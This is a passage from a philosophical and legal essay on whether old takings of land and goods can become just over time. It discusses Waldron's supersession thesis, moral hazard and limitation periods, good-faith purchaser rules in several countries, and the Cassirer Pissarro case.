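The passage of time alone changes nothing in this story, since the drought comes in a single season. A hundred years could also pass with no change that matters, or with changes that make the injustice worse. If by year 60 Dov's family owned ten other fields and Eva had no land and nowhere to live, her claim would be stronger than Ana's was in year 1.

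### Not the same as the stability argument

According to the stability argument, Eva should put up with Dov's unjust holding because disturbing it would do too much harm. If the supersession thesis applies to the field, his holding is no longer unjust. The difference affects compensation. If Eva is only tolerating an unjust holding, she can complain about every further year she goes without the field. Once changed circumstances make the holding just, she can't complain about the years that follow, though someone may still owe her family something for the eviction and the years before the change.

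The two arguments also protect different people. If G could remove F quietly, without making anyone else feel less secure, the stability argument would not protect F, but F's people would still have a right to drink. The supersession thesis can also unsettle holdings that began justly. G had a just claim to its waterhole, but lost the right to exclude others because the weather changed. Anyone who values property because it lets people plan for their grandchildren has some reason to dislike the thesis.

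Critics often object that the thesis encourages people to seize things and wait. Waldron answers that it gives nobody a reason to leave a present injustice in place, and that a taking should be stopped or reversed while it is still unjust.

### Which changes count

Waldron discusses three kinds of change, which affect Dov very differently. His waterhole example illustrates changes in population and geography. New Zealand has about twenty times as many people as it had in 1840, and the millions without Māori ancestry have no other country they could move to. Farming and technology have also transformed what the land can produce. Waldron finds it incredible that justice should require the same distribution now as it did then.

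He then applies the same test to Israeli settlements in the territories Israel occupied in 1967, assuming that establishing them was unjust. Writing in 2004, he found that the settlers did not meet it, because all of them lived within a day's walk of a state that would take them back. Dov doesn't meet it either, since he could move to another house in the village. The answer might change if the dispute concerned every field in the valley and hundreds of families had nowhere else to live.

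Changes in attachments and expectations help Dov much more. Many theories of property give weight to what a person has put into a thing, as Locke's does when a farmer mixes his labour with the soil. Waldron argues that if this bond between person and thing matters when the holder came first, it must have some weight of its own when he did not. The people who lost the thing, meanwhile, have had to build their lives around something else. If Ana's family have run a bakery in town for fifty years, the bakery is now the centre of their economic life. Eva may long for the field and even spend her life campaigning for it, but Waldron thinks this differs from the attachment people have to what they use every day.

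This is hard on Eva, because her family lost its attachment to the field only because Bram took it. Waldron admits that the conclusion may seem harsh, but he won't pretend that the field still plays a part in her life. He doesn't say how strong Dov's attachment must be, or how weak Eva's, before the field becomes his. He also warns that the law can make matters worse, because people build their expectations on what courts uphold. If a judge had wrongly confirmed Bram's title in year 3, and Cleo had bought the field relying on that judgment, a later judge might have had little choice but to protect her.

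The remaining kind of change is in the balance of forces, where Waldron draws on Hume's account of how property begins. Suppose an invasion destroys the village's courts and people stop following the rules under which the field was Ana's. Bram seizes it, hoping that whatever peace follows will leave him in possession, and it does. He acted unjustly by the old rules, but the field is his under the new convention. Waldron notes that this differs from the other two kinds of change because the principles of justice have changed as well as the facts. He adds that the argument gives someone like Bram no right to safety in the meantime. If Ana's cousins attack him before the new peace takes hold, they too are contributing to the balance of forces that will settle who owns what.

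Dov gets no help from this, since his village never lost its laws. His case for supersession therefore rests almost entirely on attachment.

### What Eva could still claim

In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Harrison (2021) accepts that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to restitution, the return of the very thing taken. He argues that they rarely defeat a claim to reparation, the redress a wrongdoer owes to the people he has injured. If F must keep drinking at G's waterhole to survive, it cannot give the water back. But it could still reserve positions in government for G's people, pay into a fund for them or, if it has nothing to spare, apologise. Harrison suggests that New Zealand's government could help Māori groups buy land within their original holdings as it comes up for sale.

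Harrison criticises Waldron for failing to distinguish the two kinds of claim in a 1992 article, which treats reparation as what present justice can override. The criticism applies less well to Waldron's 2004 essay, where he treats compensation for the original wrong as a separate question and says that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may still be due.

The distinction between restitution and reparation is of limited use to Eva. On Harrison's definitions, the rightful owner can demand restitution from whoever now has the thing, so Eva can demand the field from Dov although he has done nothing wrong. Only the injured can claim reparation, and only from the wrongdoer. If Dov's attachment has defeated her claim to the field, she must therefore seek reparation from Bram, who is probably dead. She might pursue whoever inherited the money that Cleo paid him, but they did nothing wrong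 either. Claims between tribes and governments avoid this problem because both can outlive the people who belonged to them when the wrong occurred.

Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, agrees with Harrison that reparation can still be owed when restitution no longer is, but objects to basing it on injury, because Eva may not count as injured. If Bram had not evicted Ana's family, Ana's children would have led different lives and would almost certainly have had different children. Eva exists because of the eviction, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the eviction left her worse off (the non-identity problem). After sixty years, it is also difficult to show that the eviction, rather than something since, caused whatever disadvantage she now suffers.

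Lambrecht would base claims on the wrong itself. A man who sleeps in an absent owner's bed and leaves no trace has wronged her without harming her, and he may owe her something. But Bram's eviction wronged Ana, before Eva was born. For Eva to have a claim of her own, somebody must have wronged her later, for instance by refusing to return the field while it was still rightfully hers. If Dov's attachment had already superseded her right by then, the refusal was no wrong. Eva might do better to say that she has inherited Ana's unmet claim to redress, as some philosophers argue on behalf of the descendants of American slaves, but that claim is also against Bram.

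Supersession can also be partial or temporary. Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore, whose work Lambrecht discusses, distinguish partial from full supersession. Under partial supersession, G might have to share its waterhole but keep the right to draw water first. They also distinguish final supersession from dormant supersession, which lasts only as long as the circumstances that caused it. Under dormant supersession, F might have to leave if a new waterhole appeared. Waldron had already suggested something like this in 2004, when he said that G must share at least until F's people can move elsewhere. In *Supersession*, a reply to his critics, he also accepts that supersession is a matter of degree.

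For Eva, partial supersession could mean that Dov keeps the house and garden while she gets the rest of the field, or that he stays on all of it and pays her rent. Under dormant supersession, she would have to leave him alone while he lives there, but her claim would revive if his family moved away. Dormant supersession seems to fit the reason for protecting Dov, because his attachment to his home is no reason to let him sell it to a developer and keep the money. But it leaves him with a house that he can't easily sell or borrow against, so it only partly satisfies people who want settled titles so that owners can plan.

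### Who decides what has changed

Waldron's main example is land that settlers took from Indigenous peoples, and several of his critics think his thesis misdescribes it. In *Against Supersession* (2011), Sanderson, a legal scholar and member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, argues that the injustices continue as wrongs against Indigenous people alive now. He agrees that circumstances have changed, but argues that this is no reason to avoid hard choices and probable sacrifices today.

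Waldron also thinks that keeping stolen land is a continuing injustice until something supersedes it, so the claim that the wrong continues does not by itself refute him. The disagreement is over whether anything has superseded the injustice. Sanderson doubts that a people's tie to a place disappears because other people have divided it into plots. He quotes Waldron's concession that land may remain sacred and central to a way of life a hundred years after it was taken. Eva's tie to the field is weaker than this if her family valued it only for its crops, and stronger if Ana's parents are buried there.

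Sanderson also appeals to the common law on lost property. A finder may keep a lost ring against everyone except its owner, who keeps her title no matter how long she is without it. He thinks Waldron is left with a very thin view of property, based mostly on possession. The analogy supports Eva, but the common law also lets an owner's title to land expire after twelve years of someone else's possession, so it doesn't settle which rule is fairer.

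Christie, in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*, largely sets aside the content of Waldron's argument and examines the role such arguments play in disputes over Indigenous land. In his view, they contribute to a continuing effort to remove Indigenous ideas of law and justice from the discussion. The philosopher Murdock similarly complains that Waldron's thesis helps to place both colonial injustice and Indigenous nations in an "irrecoverable chronological past". Someone has to decide which changes matter, and a theory that includes population growth and farm output may leave out duties that people owe to the land itself.

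Eva and Dov do not face this difficulty as long as they live under the same law and roughly agree about what owning a field involves. Suppose instead that Ana's people had their own law, under which a family could not sell its land or lose its tie to it, and that Bram's people set up the court that now hears the case. A judge who finds that Eva's attachment has faded would be measuring it by the standards of the people who took the field. Waldron says that people who have ended up living side by side should share what is there as though they were a new community. Eva could agree and still ask why the new community should rely only on the idea Bram's people have of what it is to lose a field.

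## Does protecting old takings encourage new ones?

If the court lets Dov keep the field in year 60, other people will hear about it, and some of them may want a neighbour's land. A rule creates moral hazard when it encourages the conduct whose effects it forgives, as theft insurance does when it makes a householder careless about locking the back door. Applied to old takings, the objection runs:

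1. A rule protects holdings that began in a taking once they have lasted long enough, or once enough has changed around them.
2. People who are thinking of taking something can learn about the rule.
3. Some of them would not bother if they expected to have to give the thing back.

Therefore the rule causes some takings that would not otherwise happen.

This is true even if Bram has never read any law. He may have noticed that families who grabbed land two generations ago still farm it. The rule also affects people who have already taken something. Bram might feel sorry in year 11 and think of returning the field, but under a twelve-year rule he would be giving up land that will almost certainly be his within months.

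### Judging a case and choosing a rule

A judge who hears Eva's claim in year 60 cannot prevent the original eviction. She has to choose between Eva and Dov, neither of whom did anything wrong, and Dov has a house on the land. A legislator choosing a rule before anyone has taken anything can still influence what Bram does, and Dov does not exist yet.

A promise never to protect a taking appeals to a legislator because, if everyone believes it, nobody takes anything and no court has to enforce it. But if Bram takes the field anyway, keeping the promise in year 60 means evicting Dov's family from their home to discourage strangers, and the judge will be tempted to make an exception. Bram can foresee this, so the promise may not deter him. Governments that vow never to pay ransoms have the same problem once there are hostages.

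A taker can also make the promise harder to keep by bringing his children, selling plots to people who know nothing of the eviction, and building a school. Waldron observed something like this in the dispute over Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Settlers looked forward to the settlements gaining legitimacy with time, and their opponents fought them urgently because they feared this.

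### What a limitation period is worth to a taker

Suppose taking the field costs Bram 40 in hired men and risk, and the field is worth 100 to him if he still has it when the limitation period ends. Each year, Ana's family has a 5% chance of getting it back. Ignore what he harvests in the meantime, and assume he values a gain in thirty years as much as a gain today.

With a twelve-year period, he has a 0.95^12, or about 54%, chance of keeping the field. The attempt costs 40 and brings in 54 on average, so it is profitable. With a thirty-year period it brings in only about 21 on average, so he loses money. He breaks even at just under eighteen years.

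If Bram must also pay a fine of 50 when the family recovers the field, his expected return under the twelve-year rule falls by 23, to 31, because he pays the fine 46% of the time.

| Limitation period | Chance of keeping the field | Expected return | Expected return with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 54% | 54 | 31 |
| 18 years | 40% | 40 | 10 |
| 30 years | 21% | 21 | -18 |

Under the twelve-year rule, any fine above about 31 makes the attempt not worth the risk, and only Bram pays the fine. Lawmakers can therefore discourage evictions while keeping the short period that protects Cleo and Dov.

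Lengthening the period is a clumsier method, and it often deters less than the table suggests. Witnesses die and papers get lost, so the yearly chance of recovery probably falls. If it dropped to 1% after the twelfth year, Bram's expected return under a thirty-year rule would be 45, and he would go ahead. A short deadline may also hurry owners into court. If it doubled the yearly chance of recovery to 10%, his return under the twelve-year rule would be only 28. But this effect depends on owners daring to sue, and Ana's family may not have dared.

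Bram also sold the field in year 8. He had a 66% chance of keeping it long enough to sell, so if Cleo suspected nothing and paid the full 100, Bram could expect 66 however long the limitation period was. A longer period would have put Cleo at risk but had little effect on him. If a court could track him down after the sale, take the money back and fine him, his expected return under the twelve-year rule would fall to 31 again.

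### Takers whom nobody can punish

These remedies need someone stronger than the taker to enforce them. A government that seizes farms appoints the judges who hear the owners' complaints, and it can rewrite the limitation period. If the yearly chance of reversal is 1%, the government's expected return is 89 under a twelve-year rule and 74 under a thirty-year rule. A fine would have to exceed 428, more than four times what the land is worth, to deter a seizure under the twelve-year rule.

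It is also unclear who would collect such a fine. Another state or an international tribunal might collect it after a war, but by then the ministers who ordered the seizure may be dead. The money would come from taxpayers, perhaps including the grandchildren of the people who lost the farms. Some private takers cannot be made to pay either, because they are bankrupt or unidentified.

When nobody can punish the taker, often the only deterrent left is the threat of taking back the land, and the people living on it may be innocent. Deterrence then conflicts with fairness to successors. Most cases of conquest and colonial settlement are like this, and Waldron had them in mind when he proposed the supersession thesis.

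### Waldron's replies

Waldron first points out that the thesis offers takers no guarantee, because the changes that would help them may never come. This is a good reply when the change is a drought, which nobody can arrange, but it is less convincing about attachment, because a taker's family will probably grow fond of the land just by staying on it. Waldron himself says that people will almost certainly become attached to a place where they have been settled for several generations.

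He adds that most settlers do not believe they are acting unjustly, so a thesis about how injustice may lapse is not addressed to them. But he concedes that the thesis offers "a measure of redemptive hope" to the people the objection is about, those who join a settlement knowing that this is wrong.

His main reply is that the thesis never excuses a present wrong, which people should still prevent or reverse at once. The result of an eviction might become just in sixty years, but he says this is "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving it alone now. Ana's neighbours therefore can't use the thesis to excuse doing nothing in year 1.

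This account of what people ought to do is sound, but the objection is about how they will behave. Bram wants to know whether he will still have the field in twelve years, not whether the eviction is just. If the neighbours are frightened or indifferent, he may still have it.

Waldron then argues that when supersession is foreseeable, there is more reason to stop the wrong now. Victims who can see that they may permanently lose their claim suffer added despair, which makes the injustice worse while it lasts. He also thinks governments have a particular duty to act early, because the law may otherwise create expectations that it later has to protect.

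This reply bears on Bram's calculation. If Ana's neighbours understood that she might lose the field through delay, they might press her case harder, and raising the yearly chance of recovery from 5% to 10% would deter him. But some victims will turn to violence. Waldron says Palestinian militants attacked the settlements so furiously partly because of the prospect that the settlements might succeed. This should worry anyone who defends old holdings for the sake of peace, because the doctrine makes fighting early more worthwhile.

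Waldron argues that if changed circumstances mean justice now favours Dov, the courts should not pretend otherwise to discourage future takers. We must do what justice requires, he says, and "let the incentives fall out as they may." Taking the field from Dov to frighten other people would use an injustice as a means. Waldron compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter worse crimes, and says that most theorists of justice reject such trade-offs, though he cites the economist Amartya Sen for something like the opposite view.

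This argument is very persuasive about the waterholes, because nobody should let children die of thirst to deter future raiders. It is weaker where the change is that someone has become attached to a place, because Dov could live in another house in the village and accept money for this one. A court that evicted him would cause him real grief, but comparing that to a hanging is a stretch.

The reply also assumes that we can settle what justice requires in year 60 without asking how the answer will affect behaviour. Waldron admits this in a footnote, where he says that his argument depends on a "non-constructivist" view of justice and that there is perhaps more to say. On a constructivist view, principles of justice are the ones people would have good reason to adopt for living together. People choosing such principles would want to know how many evictions each one would probably cause, and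 they might settle on a version of supersession that covered desperate need but not attachment to a house. Under that version, Dov would never have acquired a just claim to the field through attachment, so returning it to Eva would not be an injustice done for the sake of deterrence.

### Why the stability argument cannot borrow the last reply

Someone who defends present holdings only by their good effects cannot tell us to do justice and ignore the incentives, because Eva could say the same in reply. The stability argument already lets a wrong stand for the sake of a good result. If results justify leaving Dov in the house, they would also justify removing him whenever leaving him there did more harm than removing him. Encouraging new takings is the kind of harm the argument is supposed to prevent.

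The argument for protecting old holdings must therefore account for moral hazard, the risk that protection encourages new takings. Suppose that reopening an old holding does 10 units of damage to the neighbours' confidence, and a new eviction does 200. Leaving a hundred old holdings alone would prevent 1,000 units of damage, but five extra evictions would cancel that benefit. Whether protection would lead to five extra evictions or none is an empirical question, though Hume's rule of long possession does give takers some reason to hope that they can keep what they take if they hold it long enough.

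A defender of stability can still answer the objection for ordinary thefts, since the fine in the example discourages Bram and leaves Dov undisturbed. But this answer does not work for governments, because Hume's case for obeying usurpers rests on the bloodshed needed to remove them, which also makes them nearly impossible to punish.

### Moore and Waligore on settlers

The political theorist Margaret Moore tries to reduce the incentive to seize land by limiting when settlers gain a right to stay. She thinks people have a moral right to go on living where they have their homes, work and friendships, whether or not they own land there. But people who move in after driving others out do not start to acquire this right immediately. It depends partly on whether they can reasonably expect to stay, and clear laws against settlement make that harder.

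Her example is northern Cyprus, which Turkey invaded in 1974. The Turkish state encouraged settlers to come from the mainland, and they took land in violation of international law, so she doubts that they had a secure expectation of remaining. Turkish Cypriots who had fled there from the south of the island have a better claim, because they had lost their own homes and had to live somewhere. Europeans who settled in the Americas four hundred years ago could expect to stay, because no clear international law forbade them to settle there.

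A clear warning in year 1 addresses the problem with the legislator's promise. A government that waits until year 60 has to disappoint people who have built their lives on the land, and an early warning may reduce their number.

However, Moore accepts that the settlers' children are innocent and need a secure place to live as much as anyone. She thinks they will typically acquire a right to stay within one generation. For a taker who cares about his family, that is rather like the thirty-year limitation period in the example, which deterred Bram but left a government with an expected return of 74.

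Moore could reply that a right to stay is worth less than ownership. On her view, claims to lost property remain largely in force, and refugees who never found a secure home elsewhere may still be entitled to go back. If the right to stay were worth only half as much as the field, the government's return would fall to 37, and the seizure would no longer pay. But she also thinks that a group whose members have acquired rights to live somewhere can come to have a right to govern it, and a state that sends settlers usually wants the territory more than the farms.

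Like Moore, Timothy Waligore assumes that the right to live on a piece of land can lapse when circumstances change, and he agrees that a theory of justice should reduce the incentive to settle unjustly in the hope of later approval. But he argues that her attempt to do this by designing institutions that alter expectations fails. He also thinks she gives settlers' expectations too much weight against those of the people they dispossessed, especially Indigenous peoples.

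American colonists felt secure partly because their own governments approved of what they were doing. The peoples already living there had expected to go on using the land under their own rules, and the colonists upset those expectations first. Moore regards the earlier inhabitants' expectations as legitimate too, so the disagreement is about how much they still count once the colonists' descendants have formed expectations of their own.

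Warnings are also likely to fail if the settlers' own state contradicts them by providing subsidies, roads and soldiers. Moore allows that Russians who moved to the Baltic republics in the Soviet era might not be to blame for trusting their leaders. A state that wants its settlers to have a good claim to stay therefore has a reason to reassure them as strongly as it can.

The problem is worse for Loewe, who argues in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice* that restitution of territory must take account of citizens' legitimate expectations where the state has sanctioned them. He thinks that considering these expectations would strengthen the supersession thesis, and that Waldron pays them too little attention. This reasonably protects people who relied on their government in good faith. But if official approval strengthens a holding, a government that seizes land can provide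 that approval itself by issuing deeds immediately afterwards.

Waligore instead emphasises dormant supersession, in which the old claim can revive. This lowers the value of a taking without evicting anybody. If Eva's dormant claim made the field worth 70 to a taker instead of 100, because nobody would pay full price for it, his expected return under the twelve-year rule would be 38, just under the cost of the attempt. A government with a 1% yearly risk of reversal would still expect 62. A claim that revives only if the government's settlers leave would also do little to deter it, since it sent them there to stay.

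## Buyers of stolen goods

A fine discourages a thief only if a court can find him. Suppose Bram steals a painting from Ana's house, sells it for 1,000 to a good-faith buyer, Cleo, and vanishes. A month later Ana sees it on Cleo's wall and asks for it back. Even if the police catch Bram, he has probably spent the money, so either Ana or Cleo has to bear the loss, though both are innocent. In *Law and Culture*, Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero (2015) treat this as the simplest case of a choice every legal system faces between protecting owners and protecting people who rely on a sale.

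Cleo hasn't built her home or her life around the painting, so the changes that strengthened Dov's claim do little to support hers. Her claim depends on the fact that she bought the painting honestly.

### Five legal systems

English and American courts start from *nemo dat*, the rule that nobody can pass on a better title than they have. Bram had the painting but no title to it, so Cleo gets possession and Ana keeps her title. This is the legal form of Nozick's rule for just transfers. Merryman (2015), in *The Good Faith Acquisition of Stolen Art*, thinks the maxim is a conclusion with no reason given for it. A legislature could just as well decide that title passes with the painting.

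England long had an exception called market overt, under which someone who bought stolen goods openly and honestly in an established market became their owner. Parliament abolished the exception in 1994, but in England an owner's claim against an honest buyer still expires after six years.

In the United States the time limit often starts only when the owner finds the goods or could reasonably have found them, so a buyer may never be safe. The textbook rule is "a thief takes no title and can give none", a line quoted in Open Casebook's *Good-Faith Purchasers*. American law treats fraud differently from theft. If Bram buys the painting from Ana with a cheque that bounces, he gets a voidable title because she did mean to sell it. She can cancel the sale, but until she does, he can pass good title to an honest buyer. Section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that almost every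 state has adopted, also protects ordinary customers of a dealer to whom the owner entrusted the goods. If Ana leaves her watch for repair with a jeweller who also sells watches, and he sells it to Cleo, Cleo keeps it.

Under section 932 of the German Civil Code, an honest buyer becomes the owner even if the seller was not. Section 935 makes an exception for lost or stolen things. So if Ana lends Bram the painting and he sells it to Cleo, Cleo owns it at once. If Bram steals it and sells it to Cleo, Ana can reclaim it for ten years, unless Cleo bought it at a public auction.

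In France, the owner has three years to reclaim stolen goods, and must sometimes repay what the buyer paid. Under article 1153 of the Italian Civil Code, Cleo becomes the owner as soon as she receives the painting, even though Bram stole it. These are the rules for stolen goods:

| Country | Who wins at first | When an honest buyer is safe | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Owner | Virtually never | The owner need not repay the buyer |
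| England and Wales | Owner | After 6 years | Buying in an open market no longer helps |
| Germany | Owner | After 10 years | At once if bought at public auction |
| France | Owner | After 3 years | Until then, the owner must repay the price if the buyer bought in a market, at auction or from a professional seller |
| Italy | Buyer | At once | The buyer must be honest on delivery, and the sale must be of a kind that could transfer ownership |

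Stolen goods often cross borders, so the outcome often depends on whose law applies. Thieves took Japanese works of art from an English collector and brought them to Italy, where an Italian bought them in good faith. When he sent them to Christie's in London for sale, the collector sued. In *Winkworth v Christie's*, the English court held that Italian law governed the Italian sale, so the buyer kept them. In another case that Merryman describes, Edward Elicofon, a Brooklyn lawyer, bought two paintings from an American serviceman in 1946 and later learned that they were by Dürer. They had been stolen from a German castle where a Weimar museum was storing them. Elicofon argued for German law, but the museum argued for American law and won.

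### Who could have prevented the loss

One economic approach is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it more cheaply. Ana could have bought a better lock, and Cleo could have asked where the painting came from. Levmore (1987), in *Variety and Uniformity in the Treatment of the Good-Faith Purchaser*, argued that legal systems differ because reasonable people can disagree about whether the owner or the buyer should bear the loss, even though everyone agrees on punishing thieves.

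Schwartz and Scott, in *Rethinking the Laws of Good Faith Purchase*, argue that no rule gives both Ana and Cleo ideal incentives. Ana takes the right precautions if she would bear the full loss of the painting, and Cleo investigates properly if she would bear it, but they can't both bear the full loss.

Suppose a better lock costs Ana 60 and reduces the chance of theft from 15% to 5%. A check on the seller costs Cleo 30 and always exposes a thief, and 5% of the paintings she is offered are stolen. Anyone who faced the whole loss of 1,000 would pay for the precaution, because the lock would save Ana 100 on average and the check would save Cleo 50. Their savings under different rules are:

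| Rule | Ana's saving from the lock (cost 60) | Cleo's saving from the check (cost 30) |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer keeps the painting | 100 | 0 |
| The owner recovers it, and always finds it | 0 | 50 |
| The owner recovers it, but finds it half the time | 50 | 25 |
| They split the loss, and the owner always finds it | 50 | 25 |

Ana buys the lock only if the buyer keeps the painting, and Cleo makes the check only if Ana is certain to find it. When Ana finds it half the time, which is closer to real life, neither takes care. Splitting the loss has the same result here, though it may look fair. Merryman thinks proposals to split the loss are bound to fail.

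Schwartz and Scott propose that owners should recover their goods only if they took reasonable care. If Ana finds stolen paintings half the time, going without the lock would cost her 150 on average under this rule, while buying it would cost her 85, including its price. She therefore buys it, and she still has a reason to search for the painting if someone steals it. A check would still save Cleo only 25, so she still doesn't bother. The proposal therefore improves the owner's behaviour without making the buyer's worse. Courts would have to decide how good a lock must be, though Schwartz and Scott think simple stand-ins for negligence would make this manageable.

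In *Divergence and Convergence at the Intersection of Property and Contract*, Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero (2019) point out that buyers will pay less for goods of doubtful origin if they might have to give them back. Thieves then earn less and try less hard, which makes it cheaper for Ana to protect her house and may lead her to do more. But the lower price also means that Cleo has less to lose by skipping the check. Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero conclude that stronger protection for owners could make either person more careful or less.

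As with Bram's sale of the field, thieves earn less only if buyers are suspicious. Crawford (2024), in *The Riddle of the Good Faith Purchaser*, argues that the law should aim to discourage theft rather than do justice between owner and buyer, but he doubts that any rule about who bears the loss can discourage theft for some kinds of goods. For goods that people can register, he proposes that an owner should prevail over an honest buyer only if she registered them beforehand. Buyers would then know where to look, and thieves would have little reason to steal a car or painting they couldn't sell. This rule would work badly for people who lost their goods before a register existed.

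### What protection does for trade

Lawyers who favour protecting buyers of stolen goods often say that commerce needs this protection. Jean-Georges Sauveplanne, a Dutch comparative lawyer whom Merryman quotes, argued that goods would circulate much more slowly if every buyer had to investigate the seller's title. This is convincing for second-hand tools, but Merryman doubts that it applies to works of art, because art buyers already take their time and often research a painting's history to establish that it is genuine.

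Merryman also takes from his colleague Richard Craswell the point that protecting buyers protects owners too, since nearly every owner was once a buyer. If Cleo's purchase makes her the owner, she need not worry that an earlier victim will claim the painting, but she cannot recover it from someone who buys it from the next thief. If the law instead lets owners recover stolen goods from buyers, she can take the painting back, but an earlier victim could also take it from her. Big American dealers and auction houses reduce the risk from earlier victims' claims by guaranteeing title to their customers.

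Another argument, from Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero, is that people who buy something usually want it more than the average owner does, so letting buyers keep stolen goods tends to leave the goods with those who value them most. This may be true on average, but Ana never offered her painting for sale, perhaps because it was her grandmother's. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, and a museum can outbid most families.

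### Rules around the world

Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero asked 148 teams of lawyers in 126 jurisdictions when an honest buyer of stolen goods becomes the owner. The answers describe the law between 1981 and 2011. In private sales, the buyer becomes the owner after thirty years in South Africa, eight in Russia and five in Turkey. In 16 of the 126 jurisdictions, ownership passes immediately. Most of the others let the original owner reclaim the goods without paying the buyer anything. A larger survey, *247 Jurisdictions in the World Get the Good-Faith Purchase Problem Wrong* (2018), found at least 23 versions of the rule.

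Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero found a pattern in the differences between countries, which should look random if Levmore is right that the question is simply hard. Countries with more of what they call self-reliance, meaning respect for strangers and little regard for hierarchy, tend to protect owners more. They think fewer goods on the market are stolen in such countries, so there is less need to protect buyers.

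They used grammar to measure self-reliance, because laws about stolen goods are unlikely to have changed how people use pronouns. Italian speakers can leave out the word for "I" and have a formal word for "you", which the researchers take as signs of low self-reliance. Italy protects buyers of stolen goods immediately. Danish has neither feature, and Denmark never protects these buyers. French and Turkish each have one of the features, and France protects buyers after three years and Turkey after five.

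On their three-point scale, each step towards self-reliance is associated with roughly 6 to 7 more years of protection for owners, counting protection that never ends as thirty years. Once they allowed for self-reliance, a country's closeness to the common-law model did not help to explain the differences. But their models account for less than a fifth of the variation, and when they used surveys of trust and respect without the grammar, they found no significant link with the rule for private sales. England and the United States also share a language and a legal tradition, but owners are protected for six years in England and may be protected indefinitely in the United States.

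Almost all legal systems protect the buyer more if the owner entrusted the goods to a dishonest person than if a thief took them. They also tend to protect people who buy at a market, at an auction or from a dealer more than people who buy privately. Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero explain both patterns by asking who had more control. Ana has more control over whom she trusts with her painting than over who might steal it. Someone who buys from a dealer can reasonably expect the dealer to have checked the title.

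Most legislators therefore look at how the seller got the goods, even when the buyer is equally honest. Someone who thought only present possession mattered would have no reason to do this.

### The Cassirer painting

In 1939 Lilly Cassirer, a Jewish collector in Berlin, had to hand over a painting by Camille Pissarro to a Nazi-appointed art expert for a token sum to leave Germany. In 1958 the West German government recognised her as the legal owner and paid her 120,000 marks, according to the Portuguese broadcaster TVI's *Tribunal determina que pintura de Pissarro roubada pelos nazis pertence ao Museu* (2024). She did not know where the painting was. Baron Hans Heinrich Thyssen-Bornemisza bought it in New York in 1976, and Spain bought his collection in 1993 for a museum in Madrid. The family discovered it there in 2000, and in 2005 her grandson Claude Cassirer, who lived in California,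 sued for its return.

Under California law, a thief can never pass on good title, so the family would win. Under article 1955 of the Spanish Civil Code, a possessor becomes the owner of movable goods after three years in good faith, or six years without it. Under that rule, the museum had full title by 1999 at the latest, a year before the family knew whom to sue.

In 2019 the trial judge, John Walter, applied Spanish law and let the museum keep the painting. He also criticised Spain for departing from the Washington Principles, a 1998 international agreement on returning looted art. He said the baron should have noticed warning signs such as missing papers, as HotNews' *Muzeul Thyssen-Bornemisza din Madrid a câștigat procesul pentru dreptul de proprietate* reported.

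The outcome then depended on which law a court in California should apply. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that California's own rules for choosing between laws governed that question. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied those rules in January 2024 and again chose Spanish law. It thought that applying Californian law would seriously harm Spain's interests, while applying Spanish law would do relatively little harm to California's.

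California's legislators disagreed and passed AB 2867, which the governor signed in September 2024. It requires courts to apply Californian law when residents sue over property stolen in the Holocaust or other political persecution. In March 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's ruling and ordered it to reconsider in light of the new statute (Farmer 2025, *Twenty-Year Legal Battle over Nazi-Looted Pissarro Painting Continues*). The order did not decide who owns the painting, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court that April. The museum argues that the statute is unconstitutional, and the Los Angeles Times reported that California's attorney general had asked to join the case to defend the statute.

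Both sides have asked the trial court to decide without a trial. The judge cancelled the hearing set for 26 October 2026 and is considering the case on the written arguments, according to Infobae's *El litigio por el Pissarro del Thyssen robado por los nazis* (2026). Congress has removed the expiry date from the HEAR Act, a federal law that gives Holocaust victims and their heirs more time to claim looted art.

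The museum's best argument from stability is that buyers in Spain need to know when old claims end. It has shown the painting publicly for decades, and other museums hold works with gaps in their histories. But Spain could protect ordinary purchases and still make an exception for Nazi looting, as French courts do. In November 2026 a Paris court voided every sale of another Pissarro since the Nazis seized it from the banker Salomon Flavian in 1941, and ordered its current holder to give it up. The buyer had paid £1.2 million at Sotheby's in 2024. The listing mentioned a settlement with Flavian's heirs, but only two of them had agreed to it, according to CNN's *Paris court annuls Sotheby's sale of Pissarro painting linked to Nazi-looted art*. Mondex, the restitution firm that arranged the settlement, denies that the painting was looted and thinks the ruling warrants an appeal.

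An exception like this can surprise even a careful buyer, but it disturbs few other holdings because it covers a limited set of thefts. It does not affect the owner of an ordinary second-hand car, for example.

### Whether stability needs one rule

Italy and the United States would decide between Ana and Cleo in opposite ways, yet people in both countries buy paintings and expect to keep them. Peace and planning therefore don't depend on which of the two rules a country chooses. People need to know the rule, so that Ana can insure her painting and Cleo can decide how many questions to ask before buying.

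Dari-Mattiacci and Guerriero studied why countries have different rules. They did not measure how much theft or trade each rule produces, so one rule may still work better than another. Most goods are never stolen, so a country can choose a poor rule for cases like Cleo's without unsettling many people. Land taken in a conquest is different, because the choice between the old owners and the new buyers can affect the whole country.

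Trade between countries provides the strongest case for a single rule. When countries' laws differ, a thief can improve his buyer's title by taking the goods across a border, and the parties may spend years arguing about whose law applies. Traders would gain from a shared rule whichever one governments chose, just as Sugden's drivers gain whether they all keep left or all keep right. But governments have found it hard to agree. In 1968 a committee of UNIDROIT, an international body that drafts uniform private laws, proposed to protect honest buyers, except buyers of stolen goods. After objections, prominently from the United States, a new draft in 1975 provided that good faith would never protect buyers of stolen goods. No government would host a conference to adopt it, and UNIDROIT dropped the subject in 1985.

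Someone who says that Cleo must keep the painting for the sake of stability therefore has to explain why her confidence matters more than Ana's. Perhaps Cleo is more careful, or Ana was careless, but these reasons concern fairness and incentives, and they vary from case to case. Stability gives a stronger reason to keep whichever rule people already rely on. The Madrid museum can appeal to that reason, since California changed its law nineteen years after the family sued.

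## Reliance on rules that later change

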